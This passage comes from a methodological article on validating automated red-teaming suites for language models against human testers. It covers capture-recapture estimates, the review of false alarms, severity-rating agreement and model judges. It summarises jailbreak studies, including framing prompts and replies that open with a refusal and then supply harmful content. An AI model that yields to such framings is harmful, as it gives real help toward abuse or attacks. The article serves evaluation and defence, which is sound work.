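total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each search found and m is the number that both found. With n₁ = 120, n₂ = 165 and m = 84, the total is 121 × 166/85 − 1, or about 235. Since the searches found 201, about 34 failures remain unseen. By the same estimate, the people found about half of all the failures, so a reference list that looks long may still be far from complete.

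Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, recommend giving an interval because it carries more information than a single number. The usual variance for Chapman's formula is

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m)/[(m + 1)²(m + 2)],

which is about 94 here. The 95% interval for the total is then roughly 216 to 254, leaving between 15 and 53 unseen failures.

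All of this holds only under strict conditions. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010*, which applied the method to two sets of records, lists four: the population stays the same, the researchers can match records correctly, every case is equally likely to appear, and the two sources are independent. Testing one fixed version of the model satisfies the first condition.

Even a few matching errors can noticeably change the estimate. If the reviewers had overlooked ten genuine matches, the true overlap would be 94 and the estimate should have been about 210 instead of 235. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population*, a study of seven Cambodian cities, warns that its total would likewise have been too high if researchers had counted children twice without noticing. Using all 300 flags without review, instead of the 165 confirmed failures, would cause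 a larger error, raising the estimate to 427.

The remaining two conditions almost certainly fail in red teaming, because some failures are much easier to find than others, for people and software alike. Suppose a model has 100 easy failures and 100 hard ones, and two searches, independent within each group, each find 80% of the easy failures and 20% of the hard ones. Each search finds 80 easy and 20 hard failures, and they have 64 easy and 4 hard ones in common. With n₁ = n₂ = 100 and m = 68, the formula gives a total of about 147 failures, although there are 200. Each search also appears to have found 68% of the total when it found half. The same thing happens in disease registers. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* points out that doctors are more likely to report severe cases, and that if two lists share such a tendency,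 reporting will look more complete than it is.

Complete blind spots are worse because they don't show up in the data. If the invented model had another 100 failures in a language that neither the testers nor the suite used, n₁, n₂ and m would not change, and the estimate would still be 235.

The formula can also overestimate the number of failures in the areas searched. If the testers concentrate on agents while the suite concentrates on chat, they find fewer of the same failures, which raises the estimate. Calculating a separate estimate for each type of failure reduces both errors. In the example of easy and hard failures, separate estimates would be about right, but only if someone knew which failures were hard.

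*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) describes how epidemiologists can guarantee that a second search for cases is independent of the first by making it a random sample of the population. This works when there is a register of patients to sample from, but nobody has a register of a model's possible failures.

### Experience from software inspection

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the 1970s, and their results give some idea of how reliable it is. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the idea to Mills, who in 1972 planted artificial defects in a program and counted how many of them testers found. Planted defects later proved easier to find than natural ones. In 1973 Basin compared the defects that two testers had found,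 which is essentially the same as comparing the findings of a campaign and a suite.

Briand and colleagues tested the accuracy of such estimates using data from two experiments in which professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had searched requirements documents containing between 15 and 29 known defects. They combined the inspectors into teams of different sizes and compared each team's estimate with the actual number of defects. Most of the estimates were too low. None of the six estimators was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors, and with three, one of the better ones was typically 27% too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults, and proposed a correction based on experience from earlier inspections.

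A suite and a campaign make only two searches, which are too few to test whether they are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three sources, because testing a set of sources for dependence always requires one more source. The organisers of a campaign can get at least three with little extra work by treating each tester as a separate search, provided the testers worked independently. They then need to record everyone who found a given failure and keep those names when they merge duplicates.

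With such records they could use the jackknife, the method Briand and colleagues recommend, which allows for some failures being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it takes the number of failures seen and adds (k − 1)/k times the number that only one search found, where k is the number of searches. The invented campaign and suite have 117 failures that only one of them found, so even with k = 2 the estimated total rises from 235 to about 260, and the estimated number of unseen failures rises from 34 to 59, using the same data.

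Few people seem to have relied on these estimates in practice. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) found that most software studies had evaluated the method and that experience applying it was lacking. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) covers a setting closer to a public red-teaming competition. It describes a system that treats successive samples of bug reports from a crowd of testers as captures to predict how many bugs the software contains.

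For a release decision, underestimating the number of unseen failures is more dangerous than overestimating it, because the developer may stop looking too soon. Unless the testers and the suite deliberately searched different areas, the developer should treat the estimate of 34 unseen failures as a likely minimum.

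## Measuring false alarms

Of the hypothetical suite's 300 flags, 216 match nothing on the reference list, but some of those may be real failures that the testers missed. If the organisers counted all 216 as false alarms, they would report a precision (the share of flags that expert review confirms) of 28%, and every new failure the suite found would lower its score.

### Reviewing the unmatched flags

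The 84 matched flags need no further review, because the matching rule already required each of them to pass as a violation. Experts do have to read at least some of the other 216:

1. The organisers draw a random sample of the unmatched flags before anyone has looked at them.
2. They put the sample into the same format as the testers' reports and mix in some of those reports, both confirmed and rejected.
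3. Two experts on the type of harm judge each item under the campaign's harm policy, working separately and blind to its source, as the matching reviewers did.
4. The organisers apply the confirmed share to all the unmatched flags.

Experts who know that an item came from software may expect noise and reject it too quickly. Hiding the source of each item and mixing in confirmed findings from the human campaign reduces this bias, and also provides a check on the experts. If they reject five of 25 confirmed findings, they are holding the suite to a stricter standard than the one applied to the human testers, and they will underestimate its precision.

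*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used a similar blind check. Two doctoral students in security labelled 50 findings without seeing whether a model judge had matched them to known vulnerabilities. They agreed with each other every time and with the judge on 48. In the other two cases, the judge had rejected a genuine match. Such errors would leave real findings among the unmatched flags.

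In the invented campaign, the experts review 72 of the 216 unmatched flags and confirm 27, or 37.5%. If the same share holds for all 216, 81 are real new failures and 135 are false alarms. Precision is therefore (84 + 81)/300, or 55%.

The Wilson interval for 27 of 72 runs from 27% to 49%, so between 59 and 106 of the unmatched flags are probably real, and precision is roughly 48% to 63%. But the earlier estimate of 34 failures that neither search found treated the suite's 165 real failures as an exact count. It would be 25 with 143 real failures and 45 with 190.

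Organisers may want to review a larger share of the flags on dangerous topics. Suppose 36 of the 216 unmatched flags concern weapons. The experts review all 36 and confirm 21, then review 36 of the other 180 and confirm 12. The organisers have to estimate the real failures in each group separately and add them, which gives 21 + 180 × 12/36 = 81. Applying the overall confirmation rate of 33 out of 72, or 46%, to all 216 flags would give 99, which is too many because weapons flags are over-represented in the sample.

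### Two ways to express the same errors

False alarms make up 45% of the invented suite's flags. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is much lower. Suppose the suite spread its 100,000 attempts evenly over 10,000 test cases, and each flag came from a different case. If the scorer missed no failures, every case except the 165 correctly flagged ones was harmless. The suite flagged 135 of those 9,835 harmless cases, or about 1.4%.

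Both figures are correct. The suite wrongly flags only one harmless case in 73, but there are about 60 harmless cases for every real failure, so the false alarms add up to nearly as many as the real failures. In general,

precision = TPR × π / [TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)],

where π is the share of cases that are real failures, and TPR and FPR are the scorer's true-positive and false-positive rates, as before.

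*Agentic Security* (2026) applies this formula to the simple scorers that come with many red-teaming tools, which look for telltale phrases such as an affirmative opening. It puts their TPR at about 90% and their FPR at about 30%. If 5% of attempts really succeed, precision is about 14%, so about six out of seven reported jailbreaks are false.

Precision also falls as the model gets safer. If the developer fixed most of the invented model's failures, leaving only 33 real ones among the 10,000 cases, the same scorer would still raise about 137 false alarms. Its precision would drop from 55% to 19%, even though the scorer would be no worse at distinguishing harmful replies from harmless ones.

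The false-positive rate depends on the choice of harmless cases. Most scorers can recognise a plain refusal, so a test set full of refusals gives them a low false-positive rate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared scorers with human labels on two datasets, one of which leaves out refusals and so contains more ambiguous replies. On the other dataset, the best scorer had a false-positive rate of 5.8%. At that rate, the invented suite would have raised about 570 false alarms instead of 135.

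### Why experts reject flags

Experts should record a reason for each rejection, because different causes need different remedies. In the invented sample, they rejected 45 flags:

| Cause | In the sample | Projected total | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer error | 18 | 54 | Correct the scorer |
| Harmless or useless output | 12 | 36 | Score the usefulness of the reply |
| Disagreement over policy | 9 | 27 | Clarify the policy |
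| Unrealistic set-up | 6 | 18 | Change the test |

**Scorer error** means that the model didn't do what the scorer recorded. *Agentic Security* describes a test that reported many successful jailbreaks. Most were refusals that the scorer had flagged because they quoted the harmful phrase.

Experts can mistake a harmful reply for a refusal if they read only the start of it. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models. In a manual reading of some confirmed jailbreaks, about a fifth of the replies opened with what looked like a refusal or an educational framing, but most of these went on to supply what the attacker had asked for. One declined to help with emotional abuse and then listed the manipulation tactics as things "to recognise".

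**Harmless or useless output** means that the model answered, but the answer wouldn't help anyone cause harm. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a prompt, written as if by a satellite engineer, asks about overlooked security flaws in communication protocols. GPT-4o names problems such as missing encryption and explains how to fix them. The prompt comes from a set that, by the paper's count, succeeded against GPT-4o 82% of the time. The reply reads like ordinary security advice, and an expert might well decide that the attack failed.

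**Disagreement over policy** arises when the scorer and the experts understand a reply the same way but apply different rules. Wei and colleagues count invented personal details as data leakage if they look realistic, reasoning that plausible fake data can mislead people or aid misuse. An expert whose policy covers only real people's data would reject such a flag. Organisers should report these cases separately because they would count as real failures under a different policy. In the invented campaign, precision would rise from 55% to 64% if all 27 of these cases counted as real failures.

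**An unrealistic set-up** produces a failure that could not happen in the product. For example, a test might give an agent an administrator's password and tell it that no rules apply, when no user or outside attacker could do either. A developer could easily use this category to dismiss inconvenient results, so the organisers should decide in advance what access a real attacker might have.

If the scorer rates a real but minor failure as severe, only the severity rating is wrong. The flag itself is correct, so it isn't a false alarm.

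### Failures that the scorer passed

If experts review only flagged replies, they can estimate precision but not how many failures the scorer missed. The suite's builders could then make it look better by having it report fewer results. Suppose they raise the scorer's threshold so that the invented suite reports only its 100 most blatant results, 90 of them real. Precision rises from 55% to 90%, but the number of real failures reported falls from 165 to 90.

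Experts therefore need to read some unflagged replies too. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), team members who were experienced red-teamers, but not experts on the harms in question, labeled a stratified sample of 600 jailbreak attempts. The automated scorer, which combined three evaluators, had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. It missed 33% of those in biology and 11.4% of those in cybersecurity.

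Those rates, together with the 89% overall agreement, imply that about 245 of the 600 replies were real jailbreaks and that about 96% of the scorer's flags were correct. Reviewing only the flags would have made the scorer look excellent. The 96% also depends on real jailbreaks making up around two-fifths of the sample. If they made up 2% of a suite's cases, the same error rates would mean that about 40% of the flags were correct.

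The labellers also reviewed a second time, blind, every case where they had disagreed with the scorer. This corrects some human mistakes, but not those where the labeller and the scorer made the same mistake, so the true error rates may be somewhat higher.

*Defense-as-Skill* (2026), which tests attacks on AI agents, audited equal numbers of attacks that model judges had marked as successes and failures. Reviewers read the record of the agent's actions and checked whether the attack had achieved its specific goal. They agreed with one judge on 94% of cases and with the other on 98%. In every disagreement, the judge had marked an attack as a success although the required effect hadn't occurred, so the reviewers rejected about 12% of the first judge's successes and 4% of the second's.

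Rare failures are hard to find in a random sample of unflagged cases. The hypothetical suite left 9,700 cases unflagged. If experts read 200 of them and found no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or around 145 missed failures, almost as many as the 165 the suite reported. It's more efficient to read extra replies that fell just short of the scorer's threshold, as long as the organisers scale up the results for those replies separately from the rest.

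### The cost in expert hours

Suppose each expert in the invented campaign needs 20 minutes per flag. Two experts then spend 48 hours in total on the sample of 72. Reviewing all 216 would take 144 hours and remove the sampling error. Reviewing only 36 would take 24 hours, but if the experts confirmed the same share, the interval for precision would widen to about 45–67%. Having one expert spend six minutes on each of the 200 unflagged replies would add 20 hours.

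Reviewing false alarms can take as much time as automation saves. Wei and colleagues estimate that their system saves 3.9 hours of human work per confirmed vulnerability compared with manual testing. In the invented campaign, reviewers spend about 1.8 hours on unmatched flags for each real failure they find. If only one flag in six were real, they would spend four hours, which would cancel out a 3.9-hour saving unless the estimate already included review.

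The organisers can't reduce this cost much by hiring cheaper reviewers. A generalist can recognise a refusal that quotes a forbidden phrase, but it takes a specialist to judge whether laboratory instructions would work, and the suite was supposed to save specialists' time.

### What published audits report

Precision is difficult to work out from some published audits. Wei and colleagues say they estimated their false-positive rate through an expert audit of a stratified sample, but they give neither the sample size nor the rate. They report 89% detection accuracy, which combines errors on harmful and harmless replies. All 47 of their vulnerabilities had passed validation, so that count doesn't show how many flags the experts rejected.

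Diao and colleagues had three experts independently label 200 random entries from their own dataset and 200 from another, and took the majority label as correct. They compared these labels with the output of Llama Guard 2, the model they used as scorer, and reported F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.75. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* (here, the share of harmful entries that the scorer caught) into 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). An F1 of 0.83 is compatible with any precision from about 72% to 100%, and an F1 of 0.75 with any from 60% to 100%, so the experts might have rejected none of the scorer's flags, or more than a quarter of them in one dataset and two-fifths in the other.

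The same paper gives a precision of 0.68 for a different task, predicting which prompts would work against at least four of six small target models. Its authors trained a model to do this and tested it on 2,000 prompts. About a third of the prompts it predicted would work did not. Another model decided which attacks counted as successes, without expert review.

Franco's study gives rejection rates, but other models made the rejections. During each attack, a fast scorer flagged apparent successes, and a panel of models then judged them again. In the study's original version, from June 2026, the panel had three models, and a flag counted as a jailbreak if two of them agreed. The panel confirmed 1,620 jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 702 of Fable 5.

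A later revision added Fable 5.1 and replaced the panel with five models, at least four of which had to agree to confirm a flag. With the same number of attempts, the confirmed totals for the first two models fell to 1,315 and 620. Across all three models, the new panel confirmed 3,217 of 6,840 flags, or 47%. The share varied between campaigns, from 15.5% for one type of attack on Opus 4.8 to 93.8% for another on Fable 5.1.

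### Why a panel of models isn't an expert check

The revised version shows that one of the original panel's three members had confirmed 99% to 100% of the flags. Since two votes were enough to confirm a flag, it usually needed only one vote from the other two members.

The five newer judges also differ widely. Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20% of the flags and GPT-6 Astra Pro 66.5%. The four judges other than Gemini agreed with one another on 81% to 89% of attempts, but this doesn't prove that they were right and Gemini was wrong, because there are no human labels to check any of the judges against.

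The voting rule matters just as much. For the two types of attack that Franco ran on all three models, the success rate against Opus 4.8 was 10.39% if one of the five judges' votes was enough and 1.37% if all five had to agree. The least robust of the three models was Opus 4.8 under the most lenient rules and Fable 5.1 under the stricter ones.

Adding judges reduces errors only if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. Models from different companies may well share mistakes. For example, they might all rate confident but unworkable chemistry instructions as dangerous. A chemist who knows that the procedure would fail can correct that error.

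Franco acknowledges that nobody has audited the results by hand at scale, and that the panel "filters precision, not recall" because it reviews only what the first scorer flagged. A panel can still save experts time by sorting the flags. Experts would then check random samples of both the confirmed and the rejected flags, along with some replies that the first scorer never flagged.

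## Comparing the suite's severity ratings with those of experts

Developers often use severity to decide what they must fix before release, so a suite that finds a dangerous failure but rates it low may help them no more than one that misses it. The matching rule deliberately ignored severity. Reviewers can now check whether the suite's scorer and the experts gave similar ratings to the 84 findings that the invented suite shares with the testers. This isn't possible with every suite. Llama Guard 2, the scorer that Diao and colleagues used, outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", so there are no severity levels to compare.

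### What a severity rating combines

A severity rating usually combines how much harm could follow, how specific the reply is, whether someone could use it, and how reliably the attack works. These factors don't always go together. For example, a model may give a useless answer to a dangerous question. A dangerous answer that appears once in a thousand attempts is less worrying than one that appears every time.

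Some scorers rate these parts separately. StrongReject, one of the scorers compared in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, rates whether the model refused, and then how specific and convincing the reply is. Its ratings were among the closest to human labels. The scorer in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) focuses on usability. It checks each step of a reply and gives 0 for a refusal, 0.5 for a procedure with some correct steps but significant gaps, and 1 for a procedure that someone could follow successfully.

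Anthropic has drafted a scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Reviewers score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could discover it

The sum gives a provisional level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, they end the assessment and rate it 0.

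On this scale, the rating for the same behaviour can change over time. Anthropic's example is a model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, when presumably no other tool could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak would rate 0. Experts and the suite's scorer therefore need to rate behaviour as of the same date and against the same available tools, which is easy to forget when the scorer's instructions are a year old.

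The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, has a similar draft that scores four components from 0 to 3. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

A severity scale made for one purpose can be wrong for another. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, which ranks jailbreaks for a bug bounty, gives 40% of the weight to how many vendors and models a jailbreak affects and only 30% to how dangerous the output is. A jailbreak that produces very dangerous output from one product can therefore rank below one that produces milder output from many. That may suit an industry-wide bounty, but a developer deciding whether to release one model would want the opposite order.

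Adding up scores can also hide a serious problem among minor ones. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) instead rates a reply by its worst category of harm, because severity levels only rank problems, and two at level 2 don't add up to one at level 4.

### Writing the anchors

An anchor is a written description or example of what belongs at a given level. The same medical study has anchors for levels 1, 3 and 5 in each category of harm. For advice about treatment, "stop your insulin" is a 5 and suggesting an over-the-counter saline rinse is a 1. The scorer can choose 2 or 4 for replies in between. Microsoft bases some of its levels on what an attack affects. For example, an attack that infers sensitive properties of a model's training data is moderate if the data are confidential and low if they are general or public.

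In the invented campaign, the anchors for help with cyberattacks might read:

| Level | Anchor |
|---|---|
| Low | The reply breaks the policy but adds nothing to what a quick web search would find |
| Medium | The reply gives a working part of a serious attack, but the user would need expertise to complete it |
| High | The reply gives complete, working help with a serious attack, and does so in at least one attempt in 20 |

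These three lines don't cover every case, such as a complete answer that appears once in 50 attempts. The pilot that tests the harm policy can also reveal such gaps if two or more experts rate its failures separately and discuss the ones they rated differently. They add those cases to the anchors with the level they agreed on, and repeat this with new failures until they rarely disagree. They then freeze the anchors and give the same text to the suite's scorer.

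*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) found a gap of this kind in its rubric only after the rating was over. Two raters, working blind, graded 128 replies from medical models and disagreed about whether 22 of them were harmful. Nearly all the disputes concerned unintelligible or evasive replies in Hausa to someone describing an emergency. One rater considered them harmful because the person would not get urgent advice, while the other saw nothing harmful in the words themselves. The rubric allowed both readings, and adding one sentence to it could have resolved the ambiguity.

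### Raw agreement and kappa

The ratings of the 84 shared findings in the invented campaign look like this:

| Experts' rating | Suite: low | Suite: medium | Suite: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 34 | 6 | 0 | 40 |
| Medium | 8 | 22 | 3 | 33 |
| High | 1 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Total | 43 | 32 | 9 | 84 |

Raw agreement is the share of findings to which the suite and the experts gave the same severity rating. Here it is (34 + 22 + 6)/84, or 74%.

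Some of that agreement would occur even if the suite assigned its ratings at random. The experts rated 40 of the 84 findings low and the suite rated 43 low, so by chance alone both would choose low for 40/84 × 43/84, or 24%, of the findings. The same calculation gives 15% for medium and 1% for high, making about 41% in total. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the two sides cover:

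κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For the invented suite, κ = (0.738 − 0.407)/(1 − 0.407), or 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. With only 84 findings, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.40 to 0.72.

Plain kappa treats a finding that experts rated high and the suite rated medium the same as one the suite rated low. Linearly weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. On a three-level scale, ratings one level apart get half credit and ratings two levels apart get none. The 21 findings that are one level apart add 10.5 to the 62 exact agreements, so the weighted agreement is 72.5/84, or 86%. The agreement expected by chance also rises, to 64%, and the weighted kappa is 0.61. Some researchers use quadratic weights, which would give three-quarters credit for ratings one level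 apart and a kappa of 0.69. A developer could choose the most flattering of the three figures, so the organisers should state which version they will report before they see the ratings.

Kappa also depends on the mix of severities. Suppose a scorer correctly classifies 90% of serious findings and 90% of minor ones. If 50 findings out of 100 are serious, kappa is 0.80. If only 10 are serious, kappa falls to 0.59, even though the scorer is just as accurate, because two raters agree more often by chance when most findings are minor.

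This explains some odd published results. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, the two raters agreed about harm on 83% of replies, but kappa was only 0.22, which implies that they would have agreed on about 78% by chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared model judges with one another. In one set of comparisons, two of the judges had about 99% agreement on whether a model had refused, but kappas of only 0.51 and 0.56. For prompts about violence and extremism, the same judges had lower agreement, about 95%, but higher kappas of 0.89 and 0.93.

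The number of levels in the severity scale also affects kappa. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) attributes the low kappa between its two model judges partly to its nine-level scale. Raters have more ways to disagree slightly on such a scale, so its kappas aren't comparable with those from a three-level scale. It is safest to publish the full table of ratings so that readers can calculate whichever figure they want.

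### The high-severity findings

The weighted kappa of 0.61 is of little use for judging how the hypothetical suite handles the most important findings. The reference list has 20 high-severity findings. The suite found 11 of them but rated only six of those as high, so it both found and recognised 30% of the 20 (95% interval about 15% to 52%).

Those six would still be enough to delay the release. But once the developer had fixed them, the suite would rate nothing else on the list as high, and the model could be released with 14 serious failures. The developer would already have had records of five of them, marked medium or low.

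Overrating a finding is usually less harmful than underrating it. The suite rated three medium findings as high. If two experts spend 20 minutes each on every one, correcting those ratings takes two hours of their combined time. Overrating does become harmful when it is very common, because reviewers who keep finding trivial problems marked high will start to skim.

No version of kappa distinguishes between underrating and overrating severity. If the experts' and the suite's ratings in the table were swapped, all three kappas would stay the same, but the suite would then correctly rate six of nine high-severity findings as high, and most of its disagreements about high findings would be false warnings. Linear weights also treat the step from low to medium as equal to the step from medium to high. On a scale like Anthropic's, where each level is meant to be several times more serious than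 the last, this makes underrated high findings look much less important than they are.

A developer who holds back a release over high-severity failures mainly needs to know whether the suite and the experts agree on which failures are high-severity. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this too. The invented suite agrees with the experts on whether a finding is high-severity in 76 of the 84 cases (90%), but a suite that never rated anything high would agree in 73 (87%). The organisers should instead report the two counts that affect the decision, which are that the suite recognised six of the 11 high-severity findings and that the experts agreed with six of its nine high ratings.

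*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) shows how good average agreement can hide a complete failure at the top of the scale. It compared three leading models' severity ratings of attacks on AI agents with a built-in reference, not with experts' ratings. Each model gave the exact reference level more than 85% of the time, and every weighted kappa exceeded 0.8. Yet all three models rated every level 6 attack as level 4. They identified the worst single action, such as sending data outside the organisation, but not that a later step had made it worse. If a developer held releases only for attacks rated level 5 or above, none of these models would have flagged any of the level 6 attacks.

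The average can also make a scorer look worse than it is. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), two models rated 140 replies and gave the same harm score to only 63% of them. But their scores were within one point of each other on 98%, and their kappa on whether the tested model had complied at all was 0.90. If a developer's decision depends on compliance, most of their disagreements wouldn't change it.

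The suite can underrate a finding because its scorer made a mistake or because its attacker obtained a less complete reply than the human tester did. The experts rated the human tester's reply, while the scorer rated the suite's. To separate the two causes, experts should also rate the suite's replies without seeing the scorer's ratings. If they rated the suite's replies high for three of the five underrated findings and medium or low for the other two, the scorer would need correcting for the first three, and the suite would need a stronger attacker for the other two.

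The developer could also have experts review every flag the suite rates medium or high. That would catch 10 of the 11 high findings the suite produced, and so 10 of the 20 on the list. The experts would have to read 41 of the matched flags instead of nine, plus any unmatched flags the suite rated medium.

### How closely experts agree with each other

All of this treats the experts' rating as correct. Before looking at the suite's ratings, the organisers should have at least two experts rate each finding separately and calculate how closely they agree. If the experts' weighted kappa with each other is 0.65, the suite's 0.61 is about as good as a second expert's. If it is 0.85, the suite is clearly worse.

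A scorer can agree with the experts' consensus more closely than the experts agree with each other, so *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is slightly too strict in describing expert agreement as a ceiling. Suppose two experts' ratings correlate at 0.6 because each adds independent errors to the true severity. A perfect scorer would correlate with each expert at √0.6, or 0.77, and with their average at 0.87, because averaging cancels some of the errors. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of how models give emotional support, found a similar pattern on one hard-to-judge quality. Two experts had a kappa of 0.40 with each other, but two model judges reached 0.63 and 0.65 with the experts' average. The paper warns that this doesn't mean the models were better than the experts.

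A fairer test needs at least three experts. The organisers leave out one expert at a time, compare that expert's ratings with the average of the others' ratings, and then compare the suite's ratings with the same average. If the experts agree poorly with each other, no scorer can agree well with all of them, so a developer can't reasonably demand that the suite do so.

Published figures for expert agreement range from excellent to very poor. Jin and colleagues had three specialists in chemical and biological safety score 50 attack conversations and 50 potentially harmful replies. They measured agreement with intraclass correlations (ICCs), which estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters. The ICCs were 0.91 for how well the model had resisted and 0.85 for how harmful its replies were. When the experts' scores were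 converted into verdicts, the kappas were around 0.7.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies to invented messages about mental health. They used a five-point scale with detailed anchors and had practised together for 90 minutes, yet the intraclass correlation (ICC) for their ratings of the severity of potential harm was only 0.19. Across the eight qualities they rated, including severity, the ICC ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than on most other topics.

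Interviews showed that the psychiatrists had different ideas of a good reply, so averaging their ratings produces a standard that none of them holds. One mainly wanted to avoid direct harm, another worried that a cold but safe answer would drive people away, and the third gave high marks for boundaries only if the model explicitly said that it was an AI and not a professional. The third psychiatrist gave a 2 for boundaries to 96% of the replies that the first had given a 4.

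The contrast with Jin and colleagues probably has more than one cause. Whether a procedure would work is closer to a factual question than whether a reply to a distressed person is appropriate. ICCs are also low when the items are much alike, even if raters differ only slightly, and the psychiatrists' ratings were on average only about half a point from their shared mean. A developer can reduce disagreement about what is appropriate by choosing a policy and writing it into the anchors, but experts on self-harm will probably need more of this guidance than experts on malware.

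Other studies used annotators in place of specialists in each type of harm. In *DisaBench* (2026), four annotators rated prompts about disability. Their agreement was 0.63 on harmfulness but only 0.43 to 0.56 on aspects of severity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for any number of raters. They ranked the categories of harm almost identically but placed them at very different levels, with median ratings from 2 to 4. Raters like these would agree about which failure is worst but disagree about whether to delay a release.

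Agreement can also vary with the model under test. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), participants rated harm, and alpha was 0.82 for replies from GPT-4o but 0.53 for those from Claude Sonnet 3.5, excluding participants' ratings of their own prompts. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), annotators gave GPT-4o's replies the same rating 79% of the time, with an alpha of 0.94. Their disagreements were mostly between "not at all" and "mildly" harmful, which would rarely affect a release. Organisers should therefore measure expert agreement on findings from the model they are testing.

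### Model scorers against domain experts

Jin and colleagues also compared their experts with a model scorer, GPT-4o-mini. It ranked the items in roughly the same order as the experts, with rank correlations of 0.78 for resistance to attack and 0.63 for harm. But on 100-point scales, its scores were higher than the experts' by 24 points for resistance and 18 for harm. Because a higher resistance score means a safer model, the scorer underrated failures on that scale, while it overrated them on the harm scale. Jin and colleagues use it only to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

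The uneven size of the error is the bigger concern for a release decision. On resistance, the gap was 17 points for conversations that the scorer rated safe and 40 points for those it rated unsafe, so subtracting 24 points from every score would still leave the worst failures underrated. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and a newer one might do better, but a developer would need to check this with experts.

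*MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a model's severity scores with the judgments of two domain experts on 100 mental health dialogues. The experts judged only whether each dialogue was harmful, and the researchers counted a model score of 2 or more out of 5 as "harmful". Agreement was between 78% and 87%, with kappas from 0.33 to 0.39. The model caught more than 90% of the dialogues the experts considered harmful. The paper calls this strong alignment, but the test could not show whether the experts would have distinguished a 2 from a 5 as the model did.

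Combining several models' judgments doesn't necessarily improve agreement with humans. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three models' judgments with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The models' kappas were 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75, and a majority vote of the three reached 0.74, no better than the best model alone. The vote's agreement with the consensus ranged from 0.97 on whether a reply had failed to refer the user to help to 0.34 on whether it had embellished what the user said.

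A developer whose scorer underrates serious findings can use the experts' ratings to adjust it, as Jin and colleagues did when they mapped their scorer's harm scores onto the experts' scale. In the invented campaign, the developer would have only 11 high-severity findings to work with, and would need a new held-out campaign to test the adjusted scorer.

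## Looking for failures that both methods missed

A suite could recover all 120 findings in the invented campaign and still miss the same kinds of failure that the testers missed, and capture-recapture wouldn't reveal them.

A fair comparison makes both methods more likely to miss the same failures. If the organisers give the red-teamers and the suite's developers the same list of harms, as they should, neither group has much reason to look for anything else.

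### What a fixed list of harms leaves out

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, makes a similar argument about studies in which automated attackers beat people on standard benchmarks. A benchmark's designers choose the harms, types of attack and settings in advance, so the results show how thoroughly each attacker searched that set, but not whether the set includes the harms that will occur once people use the model. Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population a test was written for and the one that uses the model.

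Other fields have had this problem. Academic cryptographers spent about two decades judging systems by their mathematics, until a 1993 survey of cash machine fraud traced nearly all of it to faulty implementation, deployment mistakes and the exploitation of human procedures. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device read as normal.

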